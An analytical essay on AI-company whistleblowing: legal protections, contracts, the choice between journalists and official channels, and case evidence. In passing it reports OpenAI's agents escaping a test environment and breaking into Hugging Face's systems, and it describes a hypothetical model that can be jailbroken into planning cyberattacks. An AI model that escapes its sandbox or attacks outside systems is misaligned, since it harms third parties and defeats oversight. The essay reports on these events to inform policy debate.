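# Why AI insiders choose journalists over protected reporting channels

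## The channels open to an AI employee with a concern

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger inside an organisation by someone who learned of it through working there. In the AI industry, insiders are current and former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge of what a company does. They can report a concern to the employer (internal disclosure), a public authority (external disclosure), or the press or the public (public disclosure). A press leak is the passing of non-public information to a reporter without the company's permission. Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, meaning dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm, against people who make certain kinds of report, known as protected disclosures. Most press leaks in the United States are not protected disclosures. Yet many of the biggest stories in tech began with a leak, as Transformer's *Can AI embrace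 whistleblowing?* observes.

Insiders' reports matter because insiders can see what outsiders can't. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, cites evidence from other industries that whistleblower protections bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Fraud is an imperfect comparison for a dangerous AI model, since most people recognise fraud when they see it. But the reason for relying on insiders still applies, perhaps more strongly, because few people outside the leading AI companies understand how those companies build and test their systems.

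### Anonymous and confidential reports

The recipient of a confidential report knows who sent it and agrees not to reveal the name, while the recipient of an anonymous report does not know who sent it. People often confuse the two, but Transparency International Estonia's *Confidential vs. anonymous reporting* explains that the difference matters in practice because investigators usually cannot go back to an anonymous source to clarify what happened. Some hotlines address this with a two-way message box.

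Newspapers blur the distinction further by describing confidential sources as anonymous. In November 2026 two current employees of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spoke to The Washington Post "on condition of anonymity", according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. The Post interviewed them, so it presumably knew who they were. Strictly speaking, they were confidential sources, protected by a journalist's promise not to name them.

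Neither confidential nor anonymous reporting fully protects an employee's identity. Transparency International's *Open, confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that confidentiality gets harder to keep as more people learn of a report. Anonymity is also harder to keep when only a few people knew the information to begin with, according to the same organisation's *Anonymous whistleblower reports support civil courage*. If only one team has seen a test result, for example, a report about it points to that team in either case.

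### Who can receive a report, and what they can do

The closest channel for an employee with a concern is a manager or an internal hotline. OpenAI (2026) published its policy on internal reports, the Raising Concerns Policy, in January. Staff can go to a manager, HR, the legal or compliance teams, or the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI has run since April 2024 that accepts anonymous reports. A manager who receives a concern directly from an employee knows who raised it. Beyond that, OpenAI promises to share names only with a limited number of people who need to know.

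Nobody outside the company can force it to act through this route. The compliance team reviews a safety concern and may pass it to senior leadership or a board committee, but OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. The aim is to check that the right people are making the decision with enough information. An insider who believes the right people were fully informed and still decided badly could therefore get an honest review and no change. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders, rates the policy as the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies (those building the most capable models) in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), but cautions that internal policies do not by default create rights an employee can enforce. Karl Koch, co-author of the guide above, founded AIWI.

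A board of directors can overrule the executives. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's directors must also consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The attorneys general of California and Delaware secured this unusual duty as a concession when they allowed the company to restructure. But AIWI found no direct path in the policy for an employee who disagrees with an outcome to go to the board's safety committee. Compliance staff will therefore probably see the report before any director does, along with the insider's name if it was given.

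State and federal authorities have legal powers. OpenAI tells its staff that they may report to one without notifying the company, and gives as examples the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets, and the California Attorney General. The officials who handle a report learn the employee's name unless the authority takes anonymous tips. What an authority can compel depends on whether there is a law for it to enforce. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law, SB 53, when it released a coding model, which OpenAI disputed. The state can seek penalties under that law, but the group could not. The Attorney General's office told Fortune (2026) that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. An insider who reports to such an office may never find out whether anyone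 acted. Researchers often can't find out either, which is one reason there is so little evidence on confidential channels.

Employees who write to a member of Congress reveal their names to the member and staff unless they write anonymously. One member can question a company, publicly if necessary, but compelling an answer takes a subpoena, which committees issue. According to the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into outside systems, members of Congress asked about other incidents and the company was "refusing to tell" them.

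Outside safety organisations either evaluate models, often by arrangement with the developer, or support insiders with legal advice, security help and sometimes money. Neither kind can compel a company to act. They vary in how much they learn about the insider. AIWI's Third Opinion service puts an insider's question to independent experts over an encrypted tool, and the insider can stay anonymous. But AIWI warns in its *Contact Hub*, a directory of support groups, that conversations with AIWI itself are not legally privileged, so they could come out in later court proceedings. Consultations with a lawyer generally are privileged, and some of the listed groups provide lawyers.

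Talking to outside evaluators can also be risky, even for employees whose job involves it. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". All three dispute this. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says the reason he heard was that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, who is not neutral, adds that OpenAI repeated its claim without offering further evidence. The public record does not show who is right.

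The last channel is a journalist, who normally learns the employee's name (an editor may too) and has no legal power over the company. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that companies respond to publicity because they fear their own staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. The OpenAI policy that promises not to punish good-faith reports to outside authorities also lists "media leaks" as an example of misconduct.

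### The three tests of a protected disclosure

LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that the basic rule of whistleblower law is that employers may not retaliate against someone who discloses important information about wrongdoing through the proper channels. The law can't physically stop an employer from dismissing that person anyway, but it gives them a claim, usually for money or for the job back, which they then have to pursue.

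The United States has no single federal whistleblower law, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It has many federal and state statutes, each with its own rules about who is protected, what subjects they can report on, and who can receive the report. A report must meet all three requirements of a statute to be protected under it, although a different statute or a judge-made doctrine may still apply if it doesn't.

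A report can fail the first test even if it is otherwise ideal. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, without requiring them to show that anyone broke a law. But it covers only government employees, so it would not protect an engineer at an AI company who reported such a danger to the right official. Other statutes cover private employees but leave out contractors and volunteers.

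LawAI considers California's general whistleblower statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier AI companies. The statute covers reports made to the government or inside the company, but only if they concern a violation of a law or regulation, so it does not protect an employee who reports a grave danger that is legal.

The recipient test, under which protection depends on who receives the report, produces the oddest results. Dodd-Frank, the financial reform law passed after the 2008 crisis, protects people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court has held that its ban on retaliation does not cover someone who reported only inside the company and never to the SEC. AIWI flags this ruling for insiders. An employee who raises a concern internally first, as most company policies urge, therefore lacks this protection if the company fires them before they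 report to the SEC. Leaks to the press generally fail the recipient test too. Ganz and Koch note that international best practice protects public disclosure in urgent cases, but they do not recommend such protection to American legislators because they regard it as unprecedented in the United States.

The statutes LawAI compares require a reasonable or good-faith belief, so an insider who turns out to be mistaken can still qualify for protection.

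### Contracts and equity

Most insiders have signed agreements limiting what they can say long before they have a concern to report. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids sharing confidential information outside the company. A non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, and can cover even criticism based entirely on public facts. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against genuine whistleblowers, but few people want to test this in court. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that some Google DeepMind staff in Britain have contracts that bar them from criticising the company for life. British law voids any such term to the extent that it would block a protected disclosure, and in October 2026 a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Existing contracts still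 contain it. "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people," one employee said.

Employees who raise a concern may also put their pay at risk. Frontier AI companies pay much of their salaries in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees earn, or vest, this equity by staying at the company, which may be able to take it back under the contract. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic, another frontier developer, at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Dismissal can interrupt that equity, which is worth roughly $245,000 to $317,000 a year. Transformer notes that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can dismiss them without showing cause. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, then leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Employees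 on work visas also risk losing their right to stay in the country.

### Why AI is an awkward fit

Legislators wrote most whistleblower law for heavily regulated industries, where a serious danger usually breaks a rule. AI has few such rules. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose own evaluators find that a new model, with a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), can plan and execute cyberattacks that would do tens of millions of dollars of damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards its staff think are easy to evade and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, an enterprising prosecutor might find a charge that would hold up in court, but until then it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law. It is therefore doubtful whether an employee who quietly told a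 government agency would have any recourse if fired.

Something close to this happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the risk coming and warned a government body.

AIWI is more hopeful and tells insiders that they may have more protection than they think. A company that knows people are misusing its model and fails to act might be liable under computer-crime law, and a large gap between what it knows and what it tells investors might interest the SEC. On this view, the false public statement in Bullock and Arnold's example matters more than the cyberattacks because it gives the employee a possible violation to report. This seems right, but it means an engineer has to find a legal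 theory, or a lawyer who has one, before deciding whether it is safe to speak.

The evidence behind an employee's concern, such as test results and details of how a model works, is often a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because the company keeps it secret. Disclosing it wrongfully can lead to a lawsuit or even prosecution. According to LawAI, federal law grants immunity for disclosures made in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports to the government about dangers that are legal. There are decent reasons for the restriction. Without it, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring away one employee. Publishing how a model does something dangerous may also help others repeat it. A federal bill to protect reports of dangers that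 break no law was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and even that bill would not cover disclosures to the media.

Safety evaluators may also lack protection because finding and reporting danger is their job. Lawyers call statements made in the course of a job "duty speech", and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not protect it consistently. An employer can therefore argue that an evaluator who reported a danger was doing their job rather than whistleblowing.

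### An invented test case

In this invented case, an evaluator in San Francisco works for a large frontier developer, which SB 53 defines as a company that trains models using more than a set amount of computing power and has annual revenue above $500 million. The company tests whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and the evaluator learns that it has cut this testing from six weeks to five days. In its published safety framework, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, the company promises this testing but doesn't say how long it will last. The model is due to launch in nine days.

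## Three views on where a concern should go first

The evaluator in the invented case has nine days before the launch and could get three different pieces of advice. Some people would advise calling a journalist. Others would recommend a channel where a statute forbids retaliation, such as a regulator, a member of Congress or, under some laws, the company itself. In 2024 a group of AI employees proposed a compromise in which insiders would start with official channels if adequate ones exist and be free to go public if those channels fail.

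### The press first

The case for going to the press first comes mostly from people who want more outside pressure on AI companies in general. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, is one of the most forceful. He thinks AI is moving so fast that "there often just won't be time to wait for governments", and he wants critics to be able to bring down "the immediate hammer of fierce public and expert outrage". But he doesn't rank journalists above regulators, and his list of useful actions begins with staff objecting inside the company.

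Events in September 2026 gave this argument some support. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and was resigning from Anthropic, posted that neither company was "acting responsibly". The post drew more than 170 million views and led to interviews on CNN, CBS and Fox News, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Around the same time, the House of Representatives began a seven-week recess, and new AI legislation looked unlikely before the end of the year.

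Attention on that scale is hard to predict, though. William Saunders told a Senate committee in 2024 that he left OpenAI because he had lost faith in its decisions, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril". Neither drew as much attention as Coxon did, and Understanding AI offers no firm explanation for the difference. Coxon also signed his name and described what his colleagues believe rather than handing over a document, so his case is evidence about publicity and only indirectly about leaks.

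If Wiblin is right that companies fear their own staff's disapproval, and that many of those staff want to do the right thing, a news story can help by telling the evaluator's colleagues what has happened, which a confidential report to an agency can't do. Researchers on other teams may not know that the company cut the testing to five days. Once they know, they can complain to managers who need them.

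An employee can also take a concern to a journalist without identifying a law the company broke. Wiblin's example is a draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately until it leaked (he doesn't say through whom). He thinks the bill would have made it far too hard to stop a dangerous training run, because the federal government would have had to persuade a single court and each stop order would have expired after 45 days. Anthropic defended the draft at length and later said it would rewrite part of it. Lobbying for a weak bill is legal, so an employee who objected would probably have had no violation to report.

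Even a law written to cover dangers might leave some out. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that protections built around public health might not clearly cover "emerging risk from AI persuasion or other kinds of exotic risk". A reporter can write about such a risk as long as the evidence supports the story.

Officials might also fail to understand a technical warning. LawAI, which favours official channels, nearly concedes this when it recommends a designated office, partly so that reports reach the body "best equipped to process and respond" to them. But this doesn't obviously favour journalists, since a general news reporter may know no more than an official. Either would need some expertise to judge whether five days is long enough to test a model for biological risks.

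Some insiders have explained why they avoided official channels or gave up on them. One told AIWI that using such a channel would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" (*Call on AI Companies*). A law against dismissal won't much reassure an insider who expects duller projects and a slower promotion. Even if the law also covers these lesser harms, they are hard to prove.

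David Robinson, who worked on safety transparency at OpenAI, cited the pace of work as his reason when he left and published an essay in The Atlantic. He felt that he should have stayed to fight for a change in the company's thinking, but that the pace made this next to impossible, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. Like Coxon, he spoke under his own name after leaving. Both men explain why someone might give up on persuading the company from inside, but not why a current employee should call a reporter before trying a regulator.

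### A protected channel first

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the main federal bill on the subject. In remarks his office published as *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview* (2025), he said it would protect disclosures "to Congress or a federal agency or to a supervisor", a list that does not include journalists.

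Grassley presents this as a limited demand on business. He describes the government as "a referee within the free enterprise system" and says the bill isn't about "ending companies' rights to confidentiality". He also says it isn't about upending nondisclosure agreements, although his main complaint is that these agreements stop people from coming to Congress. Presumably he means that a company could still enforce them against someone who talks to a competitor or a newspaper. Companies could no longer keep a danger secret from the government, but they could keep most of their other secrets.

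Senator Grassley also insisted that legally protected disclosures are not leaks, in a dispute over a confidentiality form for federal employees, according to his office's *Grassley Takes Action to Ensure Federal Employees Know Their Whistleblower Rights*. If an insider goes to a newspaper first, a later report to an agency might still qualify for protection, but the company could then say that it fired the person for the leak, and a court would have to decide which report was the real reason.

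AI companies want staff to raise concerns internally. OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of "breaking the trust essential to our work", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. Transformer, which is sympathetic to whistleblowers, says executives have some reason to worry that a company could become unmanageable if staff could release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing.

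Koch makes a friendlier case for raising a concern internally first. He told Transformer that good internal systems "can prevent small issues from escalating into major crises". If the evaluator's managers haven't understood what a five-day test leaves out, an email might fix the problem faster than a journalist or an agency could. But if they understand and want to launch anyway, they mainly learn from the email who objects.

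Officials can also obtain evidence that a reporter can't. A reporter depends on what sources are willing to hand over, while an agency or congressional committee with the right powers can require a company to produce its records. In principle, the evaluator could tell an official which test records to ask for and so avoid the danger of copying confidential files. This only helps if the official uses the power. In April 2025, Senator Grassley asked Meta, the owner of Facebook, about its treatment of a whistleblower, but he did so in a letter, which doesn't compel an answer as a subpoena would. Fifteen months later he complained that Meta still hadn't fully answered, according to his office's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026).

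The argument from secrecy is specific to dangerous technology. Insiders could keep dangerous details from "bad actors or foreign powers" by reporting to a hotline or government office that stores sensitive information securely. LawAI suggests setting one up, and notes that companies might worry less about their trade secrets if this were the only protected route. The strength of the argument depends on what the insider wants to reveal. The prompts that got a model to help with a biological weapon should stay out of the newspapers, but an attacker would probably not benefit from knowing that testing took five days. Many complaints about AI safety concern rushed tests or broken promises, which a newspaper can describe without revealing dangerous details.

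LawAI describes AI whistleblower laws as "essentially an information-gathering authority", meaning a cheap way for the public to benefit from what insiders know. Senator Grassley similarly calls whistleblowers "one of the best ways to ensure Congress keeps pace" with the industry in his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups back his bill, including the National Whistleblower Center and the Government Accountability Project. In their letter of support, they write that insiders have exposed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal", and that these disclosures gave evidence to "the public and policymakers". The groups want a protected route to the government, but they don't seem to object to insiders informing the public.

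Much of this case concerns the law its advocates want. Sayidali and colleagues argue that an employee who believes a model is gravely dangerous "should not have to identify a statutory violation" before alerting the government, but Congress has not yet passed a law that says so for AI companies. Someone could consistently think that insiders should go to an official first once such a law exists and still hesitate to give that advice today.

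Advocates of protected channels also have to account for an alleged case of retaliation at Meta. Six employees gave information to a Senate subcommittee for a hearing in September 2025, and four of them stayed anonymous. In July 2026 Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had recently fired two of the four because they had cooperated. If the allegation is true, the two lost their jobs for using a protected channel, although they may have a legal claim that someone who leaked to a newspaper would lack.

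### The press as a fallback

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

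The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, employees are "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public", where "them" means the companies. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce any agreement that forbids criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with an employee's vested equity or other vested benefits.
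2. The company will help to provide a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees can raise concerns about risk with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation that has relevant expertise.
3. The company will support a culture of open criticism and let employees raise such concerns with the public or any of those bodies, as long as they appropriately protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
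4. The company will not retaliate against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed".

In the fourth principle, the signatories concede that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily, and that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should use it first. Until then, they say, employees "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

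The order of channels therefore applies to confidential information. Under the third principle, the evaluator could say publicly on the first day that the company doesn't take biological risks seriously enough. The cut from six weeks to five days is a harder case because it is surely confidential but may not be a trade secret. The third principle seems to allow the evaluator to publish it immediately, while the fourth suggests trying other channels first. The signatories don't say which principle should take priority.

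They also leave open who decides whether a process is adequate. They want a process that reaches the board, regulators and an independent body, and they want employees to be able to verify its anonymity. OpenAI's present arrangements probably fall short, since safety concerns go to compliance staff rather than straight to the board. An OpenAI employee could plausibly conclude that they are still free to go public. OpenAI could reply that it has an anonymous hotline and lets staff contact regulators without telling it, and that no process will satisfy someone who has already decided to talk to a reporter.

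Transformer's account of how sources behave fits this order. Its reporter, who helped The Guardian cover Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, writes that whistleblowers often approach the media "as an absolute last resort". Most first raise the concern informally, generally more than once, and almost all try an official channel without success before contacting the press or a legislator. The reporter may be right about their sources, but anyone who goes to a journalist has an incentive to say they tried everything else first.

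A recent case at OpenAI followed a similar path. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two employees emailed top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The employees warned that nobody was properly monitoring new models during testing. According to DT Next's reprint of the story, executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees say no new security measures followed. The New York Times later saw the messages. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them. It isn't clear whether the two employees used those channels or only emailed the executives, or whether they approached a regulator.

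The case also shows that treating the press as a fallback can cause delay, because an insider must first wait for another channel to fail. The public learned of the warning only after the attack it might have helped to prevent. In the invented case, the evaluator would have to decide within days whether silence from the compliance team means the process has failed or just that someone is away. The signatories set no deadline and make no explicit exception for emergencies. EU law, which protects public disclosure under certain conditions, addresses some of these problems in more detail.

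The four principles are also requests to companies, so an employee would be relying on an employer's promise, which a court might not enforce.

### Seeing a lawyer before anyone else

An insider should talk to a lawyer privately before taking any of these routes. A lawyer can check whether a statute covers the complaint and, if so, whether the order of reports matters. A lawyer may also be able to submit the report for the insider, since LawAI notes that the federal immunity for trade secrets covers disclosures made to officials "either directly or indirectly".

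That immunity applies only to suspected violations of law, so an insider worried about a danger that may be legal would be wise to describe the problem to the lawyer in general terms first, and to ask before handing over any documents. LawAI warns that protections created by judges are often hard to predict, even with a lawyer's help.

Some of the employees behind the 2024 campaign went to a regulator as well as the press. LawAI recounts that current and former OpenAI staff published the open letter and also had their lawyers write to the SEC, arguing that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke securities rules. They could go to the SEC because the agreements themselves were a possible violation. The evaluator would need a lawyer to find a possible violation within nine days.

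### Where the three views part

Some of the disagreement is about what insiders do now. If most already raise concerns with their employer first, as Transformer's reporter found and AIWI expects, then telling them to use internal channels adds little, and it is more useful to ask why those channels fail. If many go straight to a journalist, they may not know about the legal routes or may not trust them.

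People also disagree about how much the law covers. Using a protected channel is good advice only if the law protects the evaluator, which may depend on their job, the exact complaint and the office that receives it. Someone who thinks existing law covers most serious dangers will see little reason to risk a leak, but if they think it covers few of them, they will see little reason to give an official their name.

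The safety of the two routes is harder to compare, because they protect people in different ways. A source who stays anonymous may never need a legal claim, but has little to fall back on if the company identifies them. A whistleblower with a strong claim may still lose their job and spend years in court. Which route is safer depends partly on how often companies identify journalists' sources and partly on how often employees win their cases.

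The last dispute is about which route gets results. Wiblin expects public anger to move companies faster than governments can, while Grassley and LawAI want the information to reach people with legal authority. Newspaper stories are easier to count than confidential reports, so any comparison will tend to make the press look more effective. The evaluator needs to know whether anyone they tell can get the company to restore the testing before the launch.

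## Whether insiders do prefer journalists

Nobody knows what share of AI insiders with a serious concern take it to a journalist, because those who go elsewhere can't be counted. The evidence is too weak to settle the question, but it suggests that most start with their employer and look outside when the employer does too little. It comes from one collection of cases, a survey of unknown size and some research on whistleblowers in other industries.

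### Sixteen anonymous cases and six named ones

In March 2026 AIWI published a collection of whistleblowing cases from AI and big tech companies, compiled with another non-profit, Blueprint for Free Speech. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases and has published 22 so far. In six of these, the earliest from 2018, the whistleblowers gave their names. In the other 16, according to AIWI, insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Strictly speaking, most of these insiders were probably confidential rather than anonymous sources. AIWI concludes that anonymous reporting is "now far outpacing public disclosure", by which it means disclosure under one's own name.

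AIWI's choices produced both the count of 16 cases in one year and the count of six in about eight years, so the difference may not reflect a big change. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* explains that the 16 come from 30 anonymous cases AIWI had tracked. If those 30 are among the 70 cases AIWI reviewed, around 40 could be named cases, most of them still unpublished.

The six named cases also leave out some named warnings from the same twelve months, such as Mrinank Sharma's public resignation from Anthropic in February 2026. That month, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies warning about their technology, "with some quitting in protest or going public with grave concerns". One of the 16 anonymous cases relies partly on people who gave their names, including Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee. Anonymous disclosure may well have grown faster than named disclosure,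 but the collection can't establish that.

AIWI attributes six of the 16 cases to OpenAI and five to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but its own list has seven for OpenAI and six for xAI, plus two for Meta and one for Anthropic. On either count, two companies account for most of them. They may have more to hide, or more reporters may be covering them. Koch offered another explanation for OpenAI in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a podcast interview from August 2025. He repeated what he called hearsay, that OpenAI shares relatively little information between teams and also has many leaks. He suspected that each makes the other worse, because staff who can't find out what is going on talk to reporters, and the company responds by sharing even less.

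The 16 cases also cover very different kinds of news. Sorting them by what the sources disclosed and where the sources worked gives roughly this picture:

| Kind of story | Cases | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former staff describe harm to users or weaker safety work | 6 | Sexual images and child abuse material involving xAI's chatbot Grok (two cases); Grok's antisemitic output; Meta's rules for chatbots talking to children; OpenAI's shortened safety tests; the end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team |
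| Insiders describe business problems, leadership or a lack of candour | 6 | Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres; Sam Altman's dealings with OpenAI's board; OpenAI's research on job losses; OpenAI's search for leakers; departures from xAI; the performance of Meta's Llama 4 |
| Some or all of the sources worked outside the AI companies | 4 | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic; xAI's Pentagon contract; the alleged use of Grok to monitor federal workers; OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits |

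Some of these placements are debatable. The staff who described the departures from xAI also had concerns about its safety practices, so that case could move up a row. Hiding research on job losses might count as hiding a risk. But a delay in building data centres isn't a safety warning in the usual sense, and a former Pentagon official who questions a contract isn't an AI company insider. On a strict reading, the collection contains about six cases in which staff used the press to warn about danger. The report on OpenAI's tests, which the company had cut from months to days, is closest to the invented evaluator's problem.

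Counting cases also doesn't show how many people spoke. AIWI lists one source for the story about OpenAI's search for leakers, eight for the one about its safety tests, and more than 30 current and former workers for one of the xAI stories. Counting people instead of cases would make the press look more popular.

However, some of these people may not have sought out a journalist. The story about Altman and the board came from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed more than 250 people for a book. She presumably approached many of them. Someone who answers a reporter's questions hasn't necessarily considered going to a regulator and decided against it.

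### Who people tell first

AIWI labels four of the six named cases in its collection as moving from internal to external channels: those of Timnit Gebru and Jack Poulson at Google, Shane Jones at Microsoft and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla. It labels the other two, Frances Haugen's at Facebook and the joint case of Daniel Kokotajlo and the *Right to Warn* signatories, as external only. Yet AIWI also reports that all six began inside the company, and in its summary of the findings it says that a majority reported internally first. Perhaps Haugen and Kokotajlo complained informally before going outside, but AIWI doesn't explain the discrepancy, so four out of six is the safer figure.

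The same labels show that five of the six cases involved both a public disclosure and a regulatory one. Gebru's was the only case disclosed to the public but not to a regulator. This fits poorly with the claim that insiders choose the press over the authorities.

They are a mixed group, though. Krupski complained about the safety of Tesla's cars, and Poulson about a censored search engine that Google was building for the Chinese government. Their behaviour may be weak evidence of what an evaluator would do after finding that a model can help make a weapon. AIWI also asked the people involved to comment on their case studies, but not all replied.

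The anonymous cases tell us less about what insiders did before they went to journalists. AIWI says that in all of them the internal channels didn't exist for that kind of concern, were inadequate or were part of the problem. One case clearly fits, since former xAI staff told The Washington Post that safety teams had repeatedly warned management. But AIWI worked from public information and didn't ask any of the companies to check the facts, so it relies mostly on the sources' accounts.

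A collection of press stories would probably support AIWI's conclusion even if internal channels usually worked. An employee whose manager fixes the problem has little reason to call a reporter, so the cases that reach a newspaper tend to be ones where the company failed to act, however common or rare such failures are.

Evidence from finance avoids part of this problem because it doesn't depend on whistleblowers becoming famous. The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to penalties, and it keeps their identities confidential. According to LawAI, it has paid more than $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since the programme began in 2012. AIWI reports that, in SEC data, three-quarters of award recipients first tried to deal with the issue inside their organisations. This figure still leaves out employees whose companies fixed the issue, people whose tips led nowhere,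 and people who only ever spoke to a journalist.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found a lower share among well-known whistleblowers. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Beri and Baker used interviews and news reports to record who told whom and why, which typically took between 90 minutes and three hours per case.

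Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation and half outside, but by their last report more than 80% had gone outside. The outside recipients could be regulators as well as journalists, so the share who went to the press may be lower. Beri and Baker also warn that they could study only successful, well-known whistleblowers. Someone who quietly settled a problem with a manager would not be on either list, which may be why their whistleblowers were less likely to start internally than the SEC's award recipients. The mix of employers may also matter, since 43% of the cases came from government and intelligence was the most common field.

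The movement outwards is probably the most reliable finding. Beri and Baker's sample is biased towards famous cases, but they note that Vandekerckhove and Phillips found the same pattern in 2019 in research without that bias. The pattern also makes sense for AI companies, since a person who gets no answer from a manager will naturally look for someone more independent.

The timing of these reports may apply less well to AI insiders. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers in the sample made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. Wrongdoing that was ongoing and had a known end date typically lasted about three years. An employee in that position could try a manager, then a compliance office, then a regulator, and still hope to stop it. The invented evaluator has only nine days, and AI insiders under similar pressure may skip steps that other whistleblowers take and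 choose a reporter because one is quick to reach. This is a guess, but it would explain why some insiders go to the press early even if they would normally prefer another route.

Only 13% of the whistleblowers in the study sought anonymity, but this figure should not be compared with AIWI's 16 cases. Beri and Baker think fame explains their low figure, because newspapers prefer stories with an identifiable person in them. AIWI selected its 16 cases because the sources were anonymous.

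The research on motives may be more useful. Beri and Baker found apparently moral reasons in at least 87% of their cases, and tried to allow for whistleblowers' tendency to present themselves well. They also cite a 2010 study by Kesselheim and colleagues, in which drug-industry whistleblowers were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism, even though the law offered them 15–25% of any money recovered. If AI insiders are similar, an award won't be enough to bring them to an official channel, and they will want to know whether anyone there will act on the problem.

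### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI asked staff at frontier companies how confident they were that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that every respondent had little or no confidence. They argue that the government's lack of expertise stops insiders from raising concerns.

The survey was still running in August 2025, when Koch described it to The Cognitive Revolution. AIWI made a separate link for each company, shared the links through its network and directly with individuals, and then added a public call for responses. It collected no names or contact details. Neither the interview nor the article gives the number of respondents. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, June 2025) promised a fuller analysis of the results "in the coming months", but none seems to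 have appeared.

The sample could be very small. Koch also said that 55% of respondents didn't know about internal policies their companies claim to have, and that more than 90% couldn't name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. These percentages could come from several hundred people or from as few as eleven, since six out of eleven is 55% and ten out of eleven is 91%.

Sample size matters a lot when a result is unanimous. If one lab employee in five trusted the government to act, eleven employees picked at random would still all express doubt about 9% of the time, whereas fifty almost never would. AIWI also didn't pick people at random, and staff who already distrust official channels may be more willing to answer a whistleblowing charity's questions. Few respondents could name a support organisation, which is a little reassuring because it suggests that they weren't mainly people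 already involved in whistleblowing.

Even a large, representative survey with this result wouldn't show that insiders prefer journalists. The question combines doubts about whether officials would understand a warning and whether they would act on it, and an employee could have only the second doubt. The published results also include no matching question about the press, and insiders might have just as little confidence that a reporter would understand an unexpected safety test result.

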